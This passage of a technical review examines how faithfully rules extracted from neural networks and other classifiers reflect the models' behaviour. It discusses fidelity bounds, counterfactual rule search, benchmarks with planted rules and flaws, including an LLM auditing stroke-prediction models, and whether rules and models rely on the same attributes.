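| XOR of three attributes | 52.3% | 90.3–92.3% | 80.7–83.4% |

The extracted rules were much more accurate than the tree, especially on the harder task, where the tree did little better than guessing. Greedy tree learners produced both, so the rules' advantage probably came from the hidden units, as in the small XOR network.

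These data largely avoid the blame problem, because the attributes are unrelated and none can substitute for another. A classifier that ignored either of the first two attributes would be right only about half the time, so the networks and the rules must use both attributes. In the harder version, they must use all three.

The labelling formula is itself a rule set that omits the eight irrelevant attributes, and the most accurate network agrees with it on 96.3% of the examples. By the bounds from the section on proofs, redrawing all eight attributes at once can therefore change that network's output at most 7.4% of the time. Redrawing either of the first two attributes changes the label half the time, so it must change the network's output at least 42.6% of the time. On the harder task, the network from which the most accurate rules were extracted was 91.9% accurate. Redrawing the seven irrelevant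 attributes together can change its output at most 16.2% of the time, while redrawing any one relevant attribute must change it at least 33.8% of the time. The networks may depend slightly on the irrelevant attributes, so a rule that includes one isn't necessarily an extraction error.

#### A different kind of fidelity

Trieu and Son also report fidelity, but they define it as the rules' accuracy divided by the network's, which doesn't show how often the two give the same output. For the best rules on the easier task, this ratio is 94.0/96.3, or 97.6%. The network was wrong on 3.7% of the examples and the rules on 6.0%. If the rules repeated all the network's mistakes, the two disagreed on only 2.3%, and if they never made the same mistake, they disagreed on 9.7%. Fidelity in this report's sense could therefore be anywhere from 90.3% to 97.7%. For the best rules on the harder task, the ratio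 is 90.8%, but actual agreement could be as low as 75.3%.

This matters more than usual for xDNN(ASP), because its first tree predicts the training labels instead of the network's outputs.

#### Counting how often an attribute occurs

Trieu and Son measure an attribute's importance by its share of all attribute occurrences in the rules. The two relevant attributes scored highest, but they could do so even if most occurrences were of irrelevant attributes. For example, if the two relevant attributes had 15% each and the other eight had 8.75% each, the irrelevant attributes would account for 70% of all occurrences.

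In the loan network, how often an attribute appears depends on the form of the rules. The three short rules contain income three times and home ownership, credit history and debts twice each. The five rules with a fixed attribute order describe the same approvals but give different counts.

| Attribute | Share of occurrences, three short rules | Share of occurrences, five ordered rules | Interventional influence, original pool |
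|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 33% | 22% | 25% |
| Home | 22% | 22% | 12.5% |
| Credit history | 22% | 22% | 12.5% |
| Debts | 22% | 17% | 12.5% |
| Married | 0 | 17% | 0 |

In the ordered list, marriage has the same share as debts, although marriage has no effect on the network. Both rule sets reproduce the network's outputs exactly, so the problem comes from redundant conditions rather than low fidelity.

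Occurrence counts also give a condition the same weight whether its rule applies to one person in a thousand or to half the population. In xDNN(ASP), the rules for each layer remain separate, so a condition on an input attribute may occur only once even if many later rules depend on it. Substituting the rules into one another would change the counts without changing any output. Occurrence counts are therefore at best a rough guide to influence, and a poor one if the rules contain redundant conditions.

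Trieu and Son score hidden units with a similar count, multiplying how often a unit appears in rule conclusions by how often it appears in conditions. In a network with 128 hidden units, a small group accounted for most of the total score. They then trained a network with ten hidden units, which was 92.1% accurate, compared with 91.9% for the original. Ten units are therefore enough for the task, but this doesn't establish that the high-scoring units were the important ones in the original network, because the smaller network was trained from scratch.

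### Classifiers that are themselves rules

The blame problem does not arise if the model being explained is itself a rule. In *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals*, Geng, Schleich and Suciu (2022) generated 1,000 artificial classifiers for a credit dataset, using rules with two, four, six or eight conditions. Each explanation method had to recover the rule behind a refusal. An answer with exactly the right conditions is minimal, and one with extra conditions is true but redundant. An answer that lacks one of the conditions is false, because some applicants who fit the answer would be approved.

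The methods differ mainly in how they check a candidate rule. Anchors, described in the previous section, are checked against a sample of altered inputs. MinSetCover checks rules only against people in the dataset. If a bank has had few customers with ten open accounts and refused them all, MinSetCover will accept "ten open accounts" as sufficient for refusal, even if the classifier would approve other people with ten accounts.

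The two methods that Geng and colleagues recommend use counterfactuals, which are altered inputs that get a different output. A true rule can't apply to any counterfactual, so every counterfactual must violate at least one of its conditions. The search works like this for an applicant to the loan network who has a home, a long credit history and no debts, but no steady income:

1. Start with an empty rule and look for changes that would lead to approval. Adding a steady income is enough, so "no steady income" goes into the rule.
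2. Keep income fixed and search again. The other attributes can contribute at most 8, which is below the 9 needed to break even, so no counterfactual exists.
3. Stop with the rule "if there is no steady income, refuse".

| Method | How it checks a rule | True rules, two conditions | True rules, six conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | Sample of altered inputs | 61.7% | 7.8% |
| MinSetCover | People in the dataset | 44.6% | 1.3% |
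| GeneticRuleCF and GreedyRuleCF | Search for counterfactuals | 100% | 100% |

The counterfactual methods always found the minimal rule, even with eight conditions. A version of the search without counterfactuals returned false rules for 11% of the eight-condition classifiers.

The other two methods made different mistakes. Even true anchors usually had redundant conditions, so finding an attribute in one was weak evidence that it influenced the classifier. MinSetCover never returned redundant conditions, but it often left out necessary ones, so its rules were weak evidence that the attributes they omitted didn't matter. The standard is strict for anchors, which are designed for high precision and aren't guaranteed to be true everywhere. But someone who wants to know which attributes a classifier uses needs the missing conditions too, even if they rarely affect the output.

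The perfect scores are a best case, because a single rule is the kind of function these methods search for, and a trained network is usually more complicated. On two neural networks trained on real data, GeneticRuleCF returned false rules 9% and 16% of the time, and GreedyRuleCF did so 1% and 23% of the time. The actual rates could be higher, because Geng and colleagues used the same counterfactual search tool to build the rules and to check them. If the tool missed a counterexample both times, a false rule would count as true.

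### Planted rules in text decisions

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) presents a benchmark that plants rules in the instructions to language models. These models return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. They read routine clinical notes and decide how urgent each case is. Without a planted rule, they give less than a 2% probability that such a case needs immediate care. Each test adds an instruction to classify the case as immediate if the note contains a code word such as "saffron". Other versions require either of two words, any of three, or two together.

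Delaunay first checked whether the models followed the rules. The smallest model never followed them when choosing among several answers, and only 7% of the time on yes-or-no questions. The models with at least three billion parameters followed them in 85% to 96% of cases overall. Without this check, an explanation that didn't highlight "saffron" for the smallest model would have seemed wrong even though it was probably right.

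Even the models that usually followed the rules had learned something slightly different from the instruction. Most of them treated "velvetwood" as if it were the code word "velvet", and gave the correct answer for words like this only 28% to 31% of the time. A rule that tested for the exact word would match the instruction but would not describe how these models behaved.

Delaunay measured what share of the top-ranked words were code words, using only cases where a model had followed the rule. The results come from six models and a small number of notes.

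| Planted rule | Removing one word at a time | LIME | Shapley-based scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two words | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Any of three words | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Both of two words | 0.96–0.97 | 0.96–0.97 | 0.96–0.97 |

LIME fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs on altered versions of the input. LIME and the one-word test performed poorly when any one of several words could trigger the decision, because removing one word left others that could still trigger it. The necessity test for rules has the same weakness.

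Shapley-based scores find the right words but give equal credit to both in "either" and "both" rules, so they can't distinguish between them. The distinction takes only four queries. If $v$ is the model's probability of the decision with the listed words present, the test is the sign of

$$v(a,b)-v(a)-v(b)+v(\text{neither}).$$

For an ideal "either" rule, this is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, and for an ideal "both" rule it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. The sign was correct in 98% to 100% of cases. An extracted rule set can express the difference directly, by putting the two words in one rule for "both" or in separate rules for "either".

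### Planted flaws in stroke models

The previous experiments used artificial data or artificial rules. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, planted known flaws in models trained on real patient data. The data came from the International Stroke Trial and included 25 attributes recorded when patients entered the trial, such as age, blood pressure and level of consciousness. For each of two outcomes, they trained a logistic regression, an explainable boosting machine (a sum of curves, each for one or two attributes), a set of gradient-boosted trees and a neural network. They then made three flawed copies of each of these eight models, for a total of 32.

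Instead of altering the training data and hoping that the model would learn the flaw, they added it to the model's output:

$$f'(x)=f(x)+\delta(x)$$

Here *f* is the original model's log-odds and δ is the flaw, so the flawed model is certain to have it. There were three kinds:

- **A subgroup with predictions that are too low.** For example, the log-odds fall by 1 for patients who are at least 80 and have a certain stroke syndrome. A risk of 50% becomes 27%.
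- **A reversed effect.** A factor that should raise the risk lowers it by the same amount.
- **An implausible step.** The log-odds jump up or down by 1 at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment.

The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. It could choose any inputs and see the audited model's predictions, but it had no access to weights or patient data in the main experiment. It audited each model three times without knowing which ones were flawed. It had to write a surrogate formula and list any problems in a form that a program could check.

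It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses were on the same model, a logistic regression with a reversed effect for visuospatial disorder, which was the smallest reversal at 0.29 in log-odds. Since the three runs always agreed, the result is closer to 23 successes out of 24 than to 69 out of 72.

A script written to detect the flaws found all 24 by searching for subgroups, checking the direction of known risk factors and looking for large steps. The comparison favours the script, because its writers knew the three kinds of flaw and gave it a list of risk factors. But GPT-6 Astra's prompt also named the three kinds, so the study doesn't show whether the model could find a kind of flaw that nobody had described.

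#### Why most reported problems failed the check

GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. To pass the program's check, a reported step or subgroup effect had to average at least 0.25 in log-odds, and a risk factor reported as reversed had to have a negative average effect. Of the 1,089 reports that the program could check, 655 (60%) failed. Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% to fail. They sorted the failures into three groups after seeing the results.

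| Kind of report | Checkable | Passed | Real but too small | True for some patients | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 921 | 378 | 409 | 50 | 84 |
| Wrong direction | 113 | 22 | 0 | 29 | 62 |
| Subgroup | 55 | 34 | 3 | 0 | 18 |
| All | 1,089 | 434 | 412 | 79 | 164 |

Most of the failed reports described something really in the model. The largest group consisted almost entirely of small steps in the boosted trees and boosting machines, whose predictions move in steps. The median step was 0.15, enough to move a risk of 50% to about 54%. Liu and Yang set no minimum size for this group, so it includes some effects too small to matter. Another 79 reports were true for at least 5% of patients but not on average.

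The program did not find the remaining 164 reports, or 15% of all checkable reports, in the model. They might hold for some unusual patient that GPT-6 Astra constructed, or they might be false. The program did not find 9% of the reported steps, 33% of the subgroups, and 55% of the claims that an effect had the wrong direction. The overall rate is fairly low mainly because most reports were about steps.

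In 68 of the 69 successful runs, the planted flaw was first on the list, so the order helps when a model has a large flaw. But GPT-6 Astra also listed problems in 21 of its 24 runs on clean models. The first item passed the check in only six of those 21 runs, and in 11 the program could not find it in the model. A reader who doesn't know whether the model has a large flaw therefore has to check every report.

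#### A good overall fit can hide a flaw

GPT-6 Astra's surrogate formulas matched the audited models' log-odds with an average R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for formulas that an analyst fitted. GPT-6 Astra's formulas were also much longer, with a median of 128 terms against 42. Liu and Yang had expected trees to be the hardest models to describe, but the match was worst for neural networks, with an average R² of 0.941 and an average gap of 0.269 in log-odds, about twice the average across all models. One likely reason is that neural networks can combine many attributes at once, which a formula made of single attributes and pairs can only approximate. Giving GPT-6 Astra the weights of the two clean networks barely helped, raising R² from 0.947 to 0.951.

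A formula can fit a model well overall and still miss a flaw in it, as the analyst's formulas show. Apart from two interactions with age, these formulas treat each attribute's effect as independent of the others, so they have no term for a flaw that affects only patients who had taken aspirin and had a visible infarct on a scan. Yet the analyst's formula had an R² of at least 0.95 for every boosting machine, including the one with this flaw. The flaw affected just 6% of patients, so missing it had little effect on the overall fit.

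#### How the reports compare with extracted rules

A subgroup report is much like a rule, with conditions on attributes and a conclusion about the model, and anyone who can query the model can test it. A step report makes the same kind of claim as a numerical cut-off in a rule. Unlike methods that use only the training data, GPT-6 Astra can try combinations of attributes that rarely occur together, which lets it separate an influential attribute from a proxy, as TREPAN's queries do.

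However, an extracted rule describes the model's output, while a subgroup report describes how far the prediction departs from what the patient's other attributes would suggest. A report that predictions are too low for a group could therefore be correct even if the model rates everyone in it as high risk.

An attribute's absence from an audit report is also weaker evidence that it has no influence than its absence from a rule set. GPT-6 Astra listed only what it flagged as a problem, so an attribute with a large and medically sensible effect might not appear. Such an attribute is more likely to appear in the surrogate formula, but the formula is not guaranteed to be exact.

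Finally, a claim that an effect has the wrong direction combines a statement about the model with one about medicine, and extraction methods provide evidence only for the first. Such a claim can fail because the model doesn't have the reported effect or has it only for some patients. The model's outputs can show whether either is true, but not which direction is medically correct. Finding an effect in a model also doesn't show that it exists in patients. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the clean models, and only 11% held among patients who entered the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of attributes.

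## Whether rules and models rely on the same attributes

On ordinary datasets, nobody knows in advance which attributes a model uses, so researchers can't check extracted rules against a right answer, but they can compare the rules with the model. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (Bonasera and Carrizosa, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of match. External fidelity, which is fidelity as defined at the start, is agreement between the outputs of the rules and the model. Internal fidelity is agreement in how they arrive at those outputs. Researchers usually measure internal fidelity by ranking the attributes by importance in the rules and in the model, then calculating how similar the two rankings are. High external fidelity doesn't guarantee high internal fidelity.

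Comparisons of extraction methods often don't test whether the rules rely on the same attributes as the network. Vilone and Longo (2021), in *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods*, ran five methods, including TREPAN, on neural networks trained on 15 datasets. They scored the rule sets on eight measures, such as fidelity, accuracy and the number of rules, and found no method consistently better than the others. None of the measures compares the attributes in the rules with those the network uses. Vilone and Longo write that such methods assume the rules reflect the model's statistical properties if the approximation is good, but this assumption needs to be tested for attributes.

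### Same decisions, different attributes

Kozielski, Sikora and Wawrowski (2024), in *Towards consistency of rule-based explainer and black box model*, tested whether rules and models rely on the same attributes, using 30 datasets with between 3 and 561 attributes. On each dataset, they trained a random forest, a set of gradient-boosted trees and a support vector machine, which separates the classes with a boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. They then learned rules from each model's outputs, one rule per example. They built each rule by adding whichever condition most improved its precision, then pruned conditions that didn't help.

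An ideal rule set, in their view, meets three criteria: it makes the same decisions as the model, uses the same attributes and ranks them in the same order of importance. They measured the first with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of inputs on which the rules and the model agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. With two equally common outputs, a kappa of 0.83 corresponds to a fidelity of 91.5%.

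For the second criterion they used the overlap between two sets of attributes, the number in both divided by the number in either:

$$\nu=\frac{|F(R)\cap F(M)|}{|F(R)\cup F(M)|}$$

*F*(*R*) contains the attributes in one rule, and *F*(*M*) contains equally many attributes from the top of the model's importance ranking. A rule with two attributes is therefore compared with the model's top two, and sharing one of them gives an overlap of 1/3. The third measure was Kendall's tau,

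$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2},$$

where *n* is the number of attributes ranked, *C* counts the pairs that both rankings put in the same order and *D* counts the pairs they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and reversed ones −1.

The rules and models agreed well on test decisions, with an average kappa of 0.82 to 0.84 depending on the model and the rule learner. But their average attribute overlap was only 0.18 for forests, 0.24 for boosted trees and 0.25 for support vector machines. The median overlap was 0 for forests and support vector machines, so there was no shared attribute in at least half of those comparisons. Average tau was between 0.11 and 0.15.

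Even this overlap is probably partly due to chance. Two attributes picked at random from twenty have an expected overlap of 0.07 with the model's top two, but three picked from five have an expected overlap of 0.46 with the top three. Chance overlap is therefore a concern for the smaller datasets, and eight of the 30 have eight attributes or fewer.

Rules can agree closely with a model while using other attributes, partly because two accurate classifiers of the same data will agree most of the time whatever attributes they use. In a control experiment, Kozielski and colleagues fitted rules to the true labels instead of the models' outputs. With the learner they chose for their main experiments, these rules agreed with the forests and the boosted trees slightly better on test data (a kappa of 0.84 for both) than rules fitted to the models' outputs did (0.83 and 0.82). For support vector machines,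 fitting to the outputs raised kappa from 0.76 to 0.83. So for two of the three kinds of model, good agreement on new data required no information about the model.

#### Doubts about the yardstick

The low overlap doesn't prove that the rules contained the wrong attributes, because Kozielski and colleagues compared them with a ranking by permutation importance. Hooker and Mentch's simulations showed that this attribution score can overrate correlated attributes. If two attributes nearly duplicate each other, one may rank high while the rule contains the other. The overlap is then zero, and it isn't clear whether the ranking or the rule describes the model better.

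Permutation importance and rules also differ in scope, since permutation importance describes the whole model and each rule describes a group of inputs. The rule "if the applicant has no home and no long credit history, refuse" is true of the loan network and has no redundant conditions, so the network depends on both attributes. But if the attributes are unrelated, steady income ranks first in permutation importance and the other three attributes with any influence tie for second place. Depending on how the tie is broken, the rule has an overlap of 1/3 or 0, even though it is correct. The comparison also takes the rules one at a time, so it ignores that an attribute missing from one rule may appear in many others.

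None of the models was a neural network, either. The learner was given only inputs and outputs, so it can pick up a proxy in the same ways for any kind of model. But the size of the gap could differ for networks, and this study's figures can't be assumed to apply to them.

### Growing rules from an importance ranking

As a remedy, Kozielski and colleagues proposed giving the rule learner the model's importance ranking. The search may use only the top attribute at first, then the top two, and so on. In one version, all rules share a single ranking from permutation importance. In another, each rule gets its own ranking from the SHAP values for its example, although these took too long to compute for support vector machines.

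| Model | Kappa on test data, ordinary rules | Overlap, ordinary rules | Overlap, guided rules | Tau, ordinary rules | Tau, guided rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.11 | 0.68–0.69 |
| Support vector machine | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| Boosted trees | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.74–0.76 | 0.15 | 0.76–0.78 |

The improvement is large but partly circular, because the same ranking was used to guide the rules and to score them. It shows that the learner used the ranking. If permutation importance ranked a proxy highest, the guided rules would contain the proxy and score well for it. An independent check would delete each condition from a rule in turn and test the shortened rule on the model.

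One result that isn't circular is that guided rules agreed with the models' decisions less well than ordinary rules did. The difference was slight with SHAP rankings and clear with the single shared ranking. A likely reason is that some decisions depend on attributes that matter little overall, which a shared ranking ranks last.

#### The comparison with anchors

Anchors, the high-precision rules from the section on direct tests, had an average overlap of 0.34 to 0.52 with the models' top attributes, compared with 0.72 to 0.78 for guided rules. Comparing anchors with each example's own SHAP ranking didn't raise their overlap, so the mismatch of scope can't fully explain low scores. Anchors took so long to compute that this comparison covered only 21 datasets and left out all five with more than 100 attributes.

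Anchors appear to score better than the ordinary rules, but rule length could explain some of the difference. For one loan applicant, the anchor had conditions on all ten attributes in the SHAP ranking. Its overlap with the top ten is therefore a perfect 1, but naming every attribute doesn't help a reader tell which ones matter.

A rule's precision does little to narrow down which attributes a model relies on, as a leukaemia example shows. Boosted trees correctly predicted from measurements of cell markers that a patient had no genetic aberrations. Kozielski and colleagues give three rules for this prediction, none of which has an exception in the data. The guided rule tests the markers CD123, CD9, CD10 and CD22. The anchor shares CD123 and CD9 with it and adds three other markers. An ordinary rule tests only CD20 and CD13, which neither of the others uses. The rules' overlaps with the SHAP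 ranking for this patient are 0.33, 0.25 and 0, respectively. All three rules could be true of the model at once, because one decision can have several minimal sets of sufficient reasons.

A rule can use a highly ranked attribute and still be false. For a loan applicant whom the model wrongly rated as good, the guided rule was "if the instalment is between 75.18 and 76.12, good". A second guided rule, with conditions on the instalment and the amount borrowed, also covered this applicant but gave the rating "bad". Both rules had a precision of 100%, but at least one of them is false if both are meant to describe the model.

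#### An earlier version for text

The idea of steering rules by importance is older. Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2018) applied it to a neural network in *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models*. The network sorted newsgroup messages into four topics, using 30,346 attributes that recorded how prominent each word was. For every message, they calculated the gradient, which shows how a small increase in each word's value would change the score of the network's predicted topic. They replaced each word's value with 1 if increasing it would raise that score, −1 if increasing it would lower the score, and 0 if the word was absent or had no effect. They kept the 1,000 most informative words and learned rules that predict the network's chosen topic from these values.

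The rules reached an average F-score of 0.80 against the network's outputs, where the F-score combines precision with the share of cases found. On average, when a rule assigned a topic to a message, the network had assigned the same topic 95% of the time, but the rules missed 31% of the messages the network had put in each topic.

This method has its own circularity. Suppose the word "circuit" makes the network favour electronics. The word gets a 1 in a message classified as electronics but probably a −1 in one classified as medicine, because it lowers the score for medicine. The rule "if circuit = 1, electronics" then works partly because the sign already contains the network's answer. Applying the rule to a new message requires running the network first, and an F-score calculated on such inputs overstates how much the words alone explain.

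Sushil and colleagues also checked whether equally good rule sets resemble one another. They ran the learner with many settings and compared the best rule set for each topic with those whose F-scores were within 1% of it. The rule sets classified 93% to 98% of messages identically but shared only 48% to 90% of their rules. For cryptography, they agreed on 97% of messages and shared about half of their rules. The count of shared rules is strict, since rules that differ in one condition count as different. By the 1995 criterion of consistency, these rule sets would still look almost interchangeable. Sushil and colleagues acknowledge that if several words usually occur together, the method may find only one of them.

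### Counting the splits in a forest

For tree-based models, researchers can look directly at which attributes the trees test instead of using attribution scores. Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) did this in *Interpreting Random Forests*, the broadest comparison so far, which covered 12 surrogate and rule methods, 11 simulations and 67 benchmark datasets. They measured separately how closely each method matched a forest's predictions and how closely it matched the forest's use of attributes.

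The two measures often favoured different methods. In an XOR simulation with 20 attributes, two of them relevant, RuleFit matched the forest's predictions best but matched its attributes poorly. On the benchmark datasets with numerical outcomes, trees with a linear formula in each leaf had the closest predictions on 23 of 28. Selecting the single most typical tree from the forest gave the closest match in attributes, but that tree's predictions were comparatively far from the forest's. The measures conflicted less on classification tasks. A method that builds its rule list from paths in the forest's own trees had the best average rank for predictions and was second only to the typical tree for attributes.

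Mairhöfer and colleagues conclude that agreement in predictions is not enough to explain a forest. That is well supported, but counting a forest's splits is also a poor guide to influence. At each split, a forest considers only a random selection of attributes. In the XOR simulation this would be four of the 20, so at 63% of splits neither relevant attribute is available and the tree has to use an irrelevant one or stop. Averaging over 500 trees cancels much of these splits' effect on the output, but they still count towards the forest's use of attributes. This would explain why the typical tree scored best on attributes in the simulation even though it tested most of the irrelevant ones. Two other methods used only the two relevant attributes and scored lower as a result.

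Neural networks don't have splits to count. The nearest equivalent would be to count nonzero weights, which fails for the reasons given for EC-DT.

### Rules that outperform their network

Extracted rules are sometimes more accurate than the network they came from. Zhou noted in 2004 that several studies had reported this. He distinguished rule extraction *using* neural networks, which seeks a good readable classifier, from rule extraction *for* neural networks, which seeks to understand the network. Rules that outperform the network suit only the first goal, because raising their fidelity to 100% would lower their accuracy to the network's.

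*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) is a recent example. Its method shares only its name with the early one-hidden-layer method. It starts with 100 candidate rule sets and improves them over 200 generations by recombining and randomly altering them. The search favours the rule sets with the highest fidelity, meaning those that most often match the network's outputs on the training inputs. Kodavanti and colleagues tested the method on three medical datasets. They trained each network on the middle 80%, 90% or 95% of the data and held back the patients with extreme values.

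The rules were usually a little less accurate than the network on ordinary patients, but they were more accurate on the extreme patients in seven of nine comparisons. Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that the network smooths out noise in the labels and that compact rules then capture general principles, which work better on unusual patients.

They report accuracy on the true labels but not fidelity on held-out patients. As with Trieu and Son's rules, the accuracies still set limits on fidelity, because the rate at which the rules and the network disagree is at least the difference between their accuracies and at most the sum of their error rates. The table gives these limits for four of the nine comparisons on extreme patients.

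| Dataset and training share | Network accuracy | Rule accuracy | Possible fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 80% | 75.9% | 90.9% | 66.8–85.0% |
| Heart disease, 95% | 71.9% | 85.7% | 57.6–86.2% |
| Diabetes, 90% | 69.7% | 70.6% | 40.3–99.1% |
| Breast cancer, 95% | 98.7% | 93.3% | 92.0–94.6% |

The rules in the first row have the largest lead over their network, but they disagree with it on at least 15% of extreme patients. Only the rules in the last row are certain to match their network more than 90% of the time, and they do worse than it does. The first row's rules would mislead an auditor about how the network treats unusual patients in exactly the cases where they improve on it.

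In the first row's experiment, the network classified every ordinary patient correctly, so the rules' 94.7% accuracy on these patients is also their fidelity. Kodavanti and colleagues' rule sets averaged 38.6 conditions when the search optimized fidelity alone and 1.5 when it also rewarded brevity, yet both kinds reached 94.7%. A rule set with one or two conditions has to omit most of the attributes. By the bound proved earlier, redrawing all the omitted attributes, conditional on the rest, can change the output of a network matched this well at most 10.6% of the time. The omitted attributes' interventional influence could be much larger, because some of this dataset's measurements nearly duplicate each other.

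#### Rules from artificial inputs

Kodavanti and colleagues also extracted rules without the original data by drawing random values within each attribute's range and recording the network's outputs. On ordinary patients, these rules were less accurate than those from real data in all nine comparisons. With the breast-cancer network trained on the middle 95%, for example, accuracy fell from 89.9% to 82.4%. The researchers attribute the drop to the network's unreliable behavior where it had little training data, which they regard as noise.

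Rules meant to help someone understand the network should describe that behavior too. Random inputs, like TREPAN's queries, can also separate an attribute the network uses from its proxies. The less accurate rules may therefore contain better evidence about influence. The experiment can't show whether they do, because it didn't measure how well either set of rules matched the network on artificial inputs.

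Eshbaugh found a similar reversal with the house-price network mentioned at the start, which was trained on the middle 80% of the income range. In that range, the linear surrogate's typical error in predicting prices was 0.199 larger than the network's, but in the highest tenth it was 0.086 smaller. The surrogate matched the network about as well in both ranges, so a change in its accuracy relative to the network's does not show that its fidelity has changed.

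### Choosing what the attributes have to match

Imprecision alone does not explain the disagreements between these measures. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines eight tests of whether an explanation accurately reflects a model's behavior on an input. Two resemble the sufficiency and necessity tests for rules. Sufficiency keeps only the selected attributes, and comprehensiveness removes them all at once. A third, infidelity, measures how well attribution scores predict the changes in output when the input is altered. The paper proves that any two of these three can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

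An example shows how sufficiency and comprehensiveness can differ. Suppose a lender's network approves anyone who has both a steady income and a home, or both a guarantor and savings. An applicant has all four. "Removing" an attribute means changing it to "no".

| Selected attributes | Output if only these are kept | Output if these are removed |
|---|---|---|
| Income and home | Approve | Approve |
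| Income and guarantor | Refuse | Refuse |

Income and a home together pass the sufficiency test but fail the comprehensiveness test, while income and a guarantor together fail the sufficiency test but pass the comprehensiveness test. Yet the rule "approve if the applicant has a steady income and a home" is true and has no redundant conditions, and the network depends on all four attributes.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither test is correct in general. They say that requiring an explanation to be accurate is incomplete until someone specifies what the explanation claims, which depends on its use. Their case study is the notice that US lenders must send to rejected applicants, stating the principal reasons for the refusal. The official interpretation of the regulation gives two example methods. A lender may name the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of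 those who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. The two methods can give different reasons for the same refusal.

Their analysis covers attribution scores and selected sets of attributes, not rule sets, but a rule applied to one decision also selects a set of attributes. A rule gives sufficient conditions for an output, so it is true if the model gives that output whenever the conditions hold. Overlap with a permutation ranking measures whether the rule uses the attributes whose scrambling most reduces the model's accuracy, and a true rule can score low on this. But the rule's truth doesn't establish that the model relies mainly on these attributes, and an overlap of 0.2 is a serious problem for a reader who draws that conclusion.

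## Rules extracted from different views of the input

Rule sets for one network can also differ in their attributes because they describe the input in different terms. If a network predicts a shopper's age group from a list of purchases, its rules could test single products, product groups such as baby food, or units inside the network. Rules about its predictions could also use the shopper's postcode, which the network never receives. Each way of describing the same inputs is a view. *A redescription mining framework for post-hoc explaining and relating deep learning models* (Mihelčić, Grubišić and Keber, 2025) defines views as separate tables of attributes for the same cases, such as one table of patients' genes and another of their physical traits.

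### The highest fidelity a view allows

Formally, a view is a function *g* that turns an input *x* into the values *g*(*x*) that the rules may test. A rule set in that view gives the same output to all inputs with the same *g*(*x*). For each value *z*, it can do no better than pick the network's most common output, so the highest fidelity any rule set can reach is

$$F^*(g)=\sum_z \Pr[g(X)=z]\,\max_y \Pr[f(X)=y\mid g(X)=z].$$

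As an example, suppose the two-attribute network from the section on proofs uses home ownership and ignores home insurance, and an output of 1 means "approve". As before, each attribute is present in half of all cases, and the two agree 95% of the time. In a view that contains only home ownership, each value goes with a single output, so the ceiling is 100%. In a view that contains only insurance, the network approves 95% of the insured and refuses 95% of the uninsured, so the ceiling is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.95, or 95%.

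| View | Ceiling if the two agree 95% of the time | Ceiling if they agree 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Home ownership | 100% | 100% |
| Insurance | 95% | 99% |
| How many of the two the applicant has | 97.5% | 99.5% |

The last view replaces home ownership, which the network uses, and insurance, its proxy, with a count of how many of the two an applicant has. All applicants with a count of 0 get one output, and all with a count of 2 get the other. Half of those with a count of 1 own a home, so any rule based on the count gets half of them wrong. Rules based on the count can reach higher accuracy than rules based on insurance alone, but they can't show which of the two attributes the network uses.

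A rule set based on home ownership and one based on insurance give different outputs only for applicants who have one without the other. The network's output for a single such applicant shows which rule set matches it. If an applicant has both or neither with probability *a*, the chance that *n* random test cases include no such applicant is $a^n$. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 59 test cases when *a* is 95% and 299 when it is 99%.

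This is the best case, because the home-ownership rules are always right. Suppose instead that both rule sets make mistakes, and the better one matches the network on 70% of the inputs where they differ. A standard statistical test at the 5% level then needs about 47 such inputs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That takes about 940 test cases if the rule sets agree on 95% of inputs, and 4,700 if they agree on 99%. An analyst who can run the network on invented inputs can avoid collecting that many cases by entering an applicant who has a home but no insurance.

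A view calculated from another also can't have a higher fidelity ceiling than the original, because merging inputs only removes distinctions. The ceiling for raw attributes is always 100%. Grouped attributes can still produce rules with higher fidelity than raw attributes do in practice, because short rules rarely get near the ceiling.

### Grouped attributes

*Metafeatures-Based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (Ramon, Martens and colleagues, 2021) compares raw and grouped attributes on nine datasets of Facebook likes, film viewing, purchases, text and similar records. Each dataset has between 1,682 and 190,991 raw attributes, nearly all of them zero for any one person. The models were logistic regressions, which are black boxes here only because they have so many weights.

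Ramon and colleagues call their groups metafeatures and build most of them automatically:

1. Split the table of people and attributes into two smaller tables, one linking people to groups and one linking groups to attributes. This tends to group attributes that occur together.
2. Assign each attribute to the one group it is most strongly linked to.
3. For each person, calculate what share of their active attributes falls in each group.

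A metafeature might be the share of a person's likes that went to football pages. The researchers fitted decision trees to the model's outputs in both views of the input. Each tree was at most five tests deep, so a rule set had at most 32 rules with up to five conditions each.

They also measured how stable the choice of attributes was by extracting rules from ten random resamples of the training data and comparing every pair of attribute sets with the overlap measure from the previous section. The model stayed the same throughout, so any differences came from the extraction. The table shows six of the nine datasets. The baseline is the approximate fidelity of a rule set with no conditions, which always gives the model's more common output.

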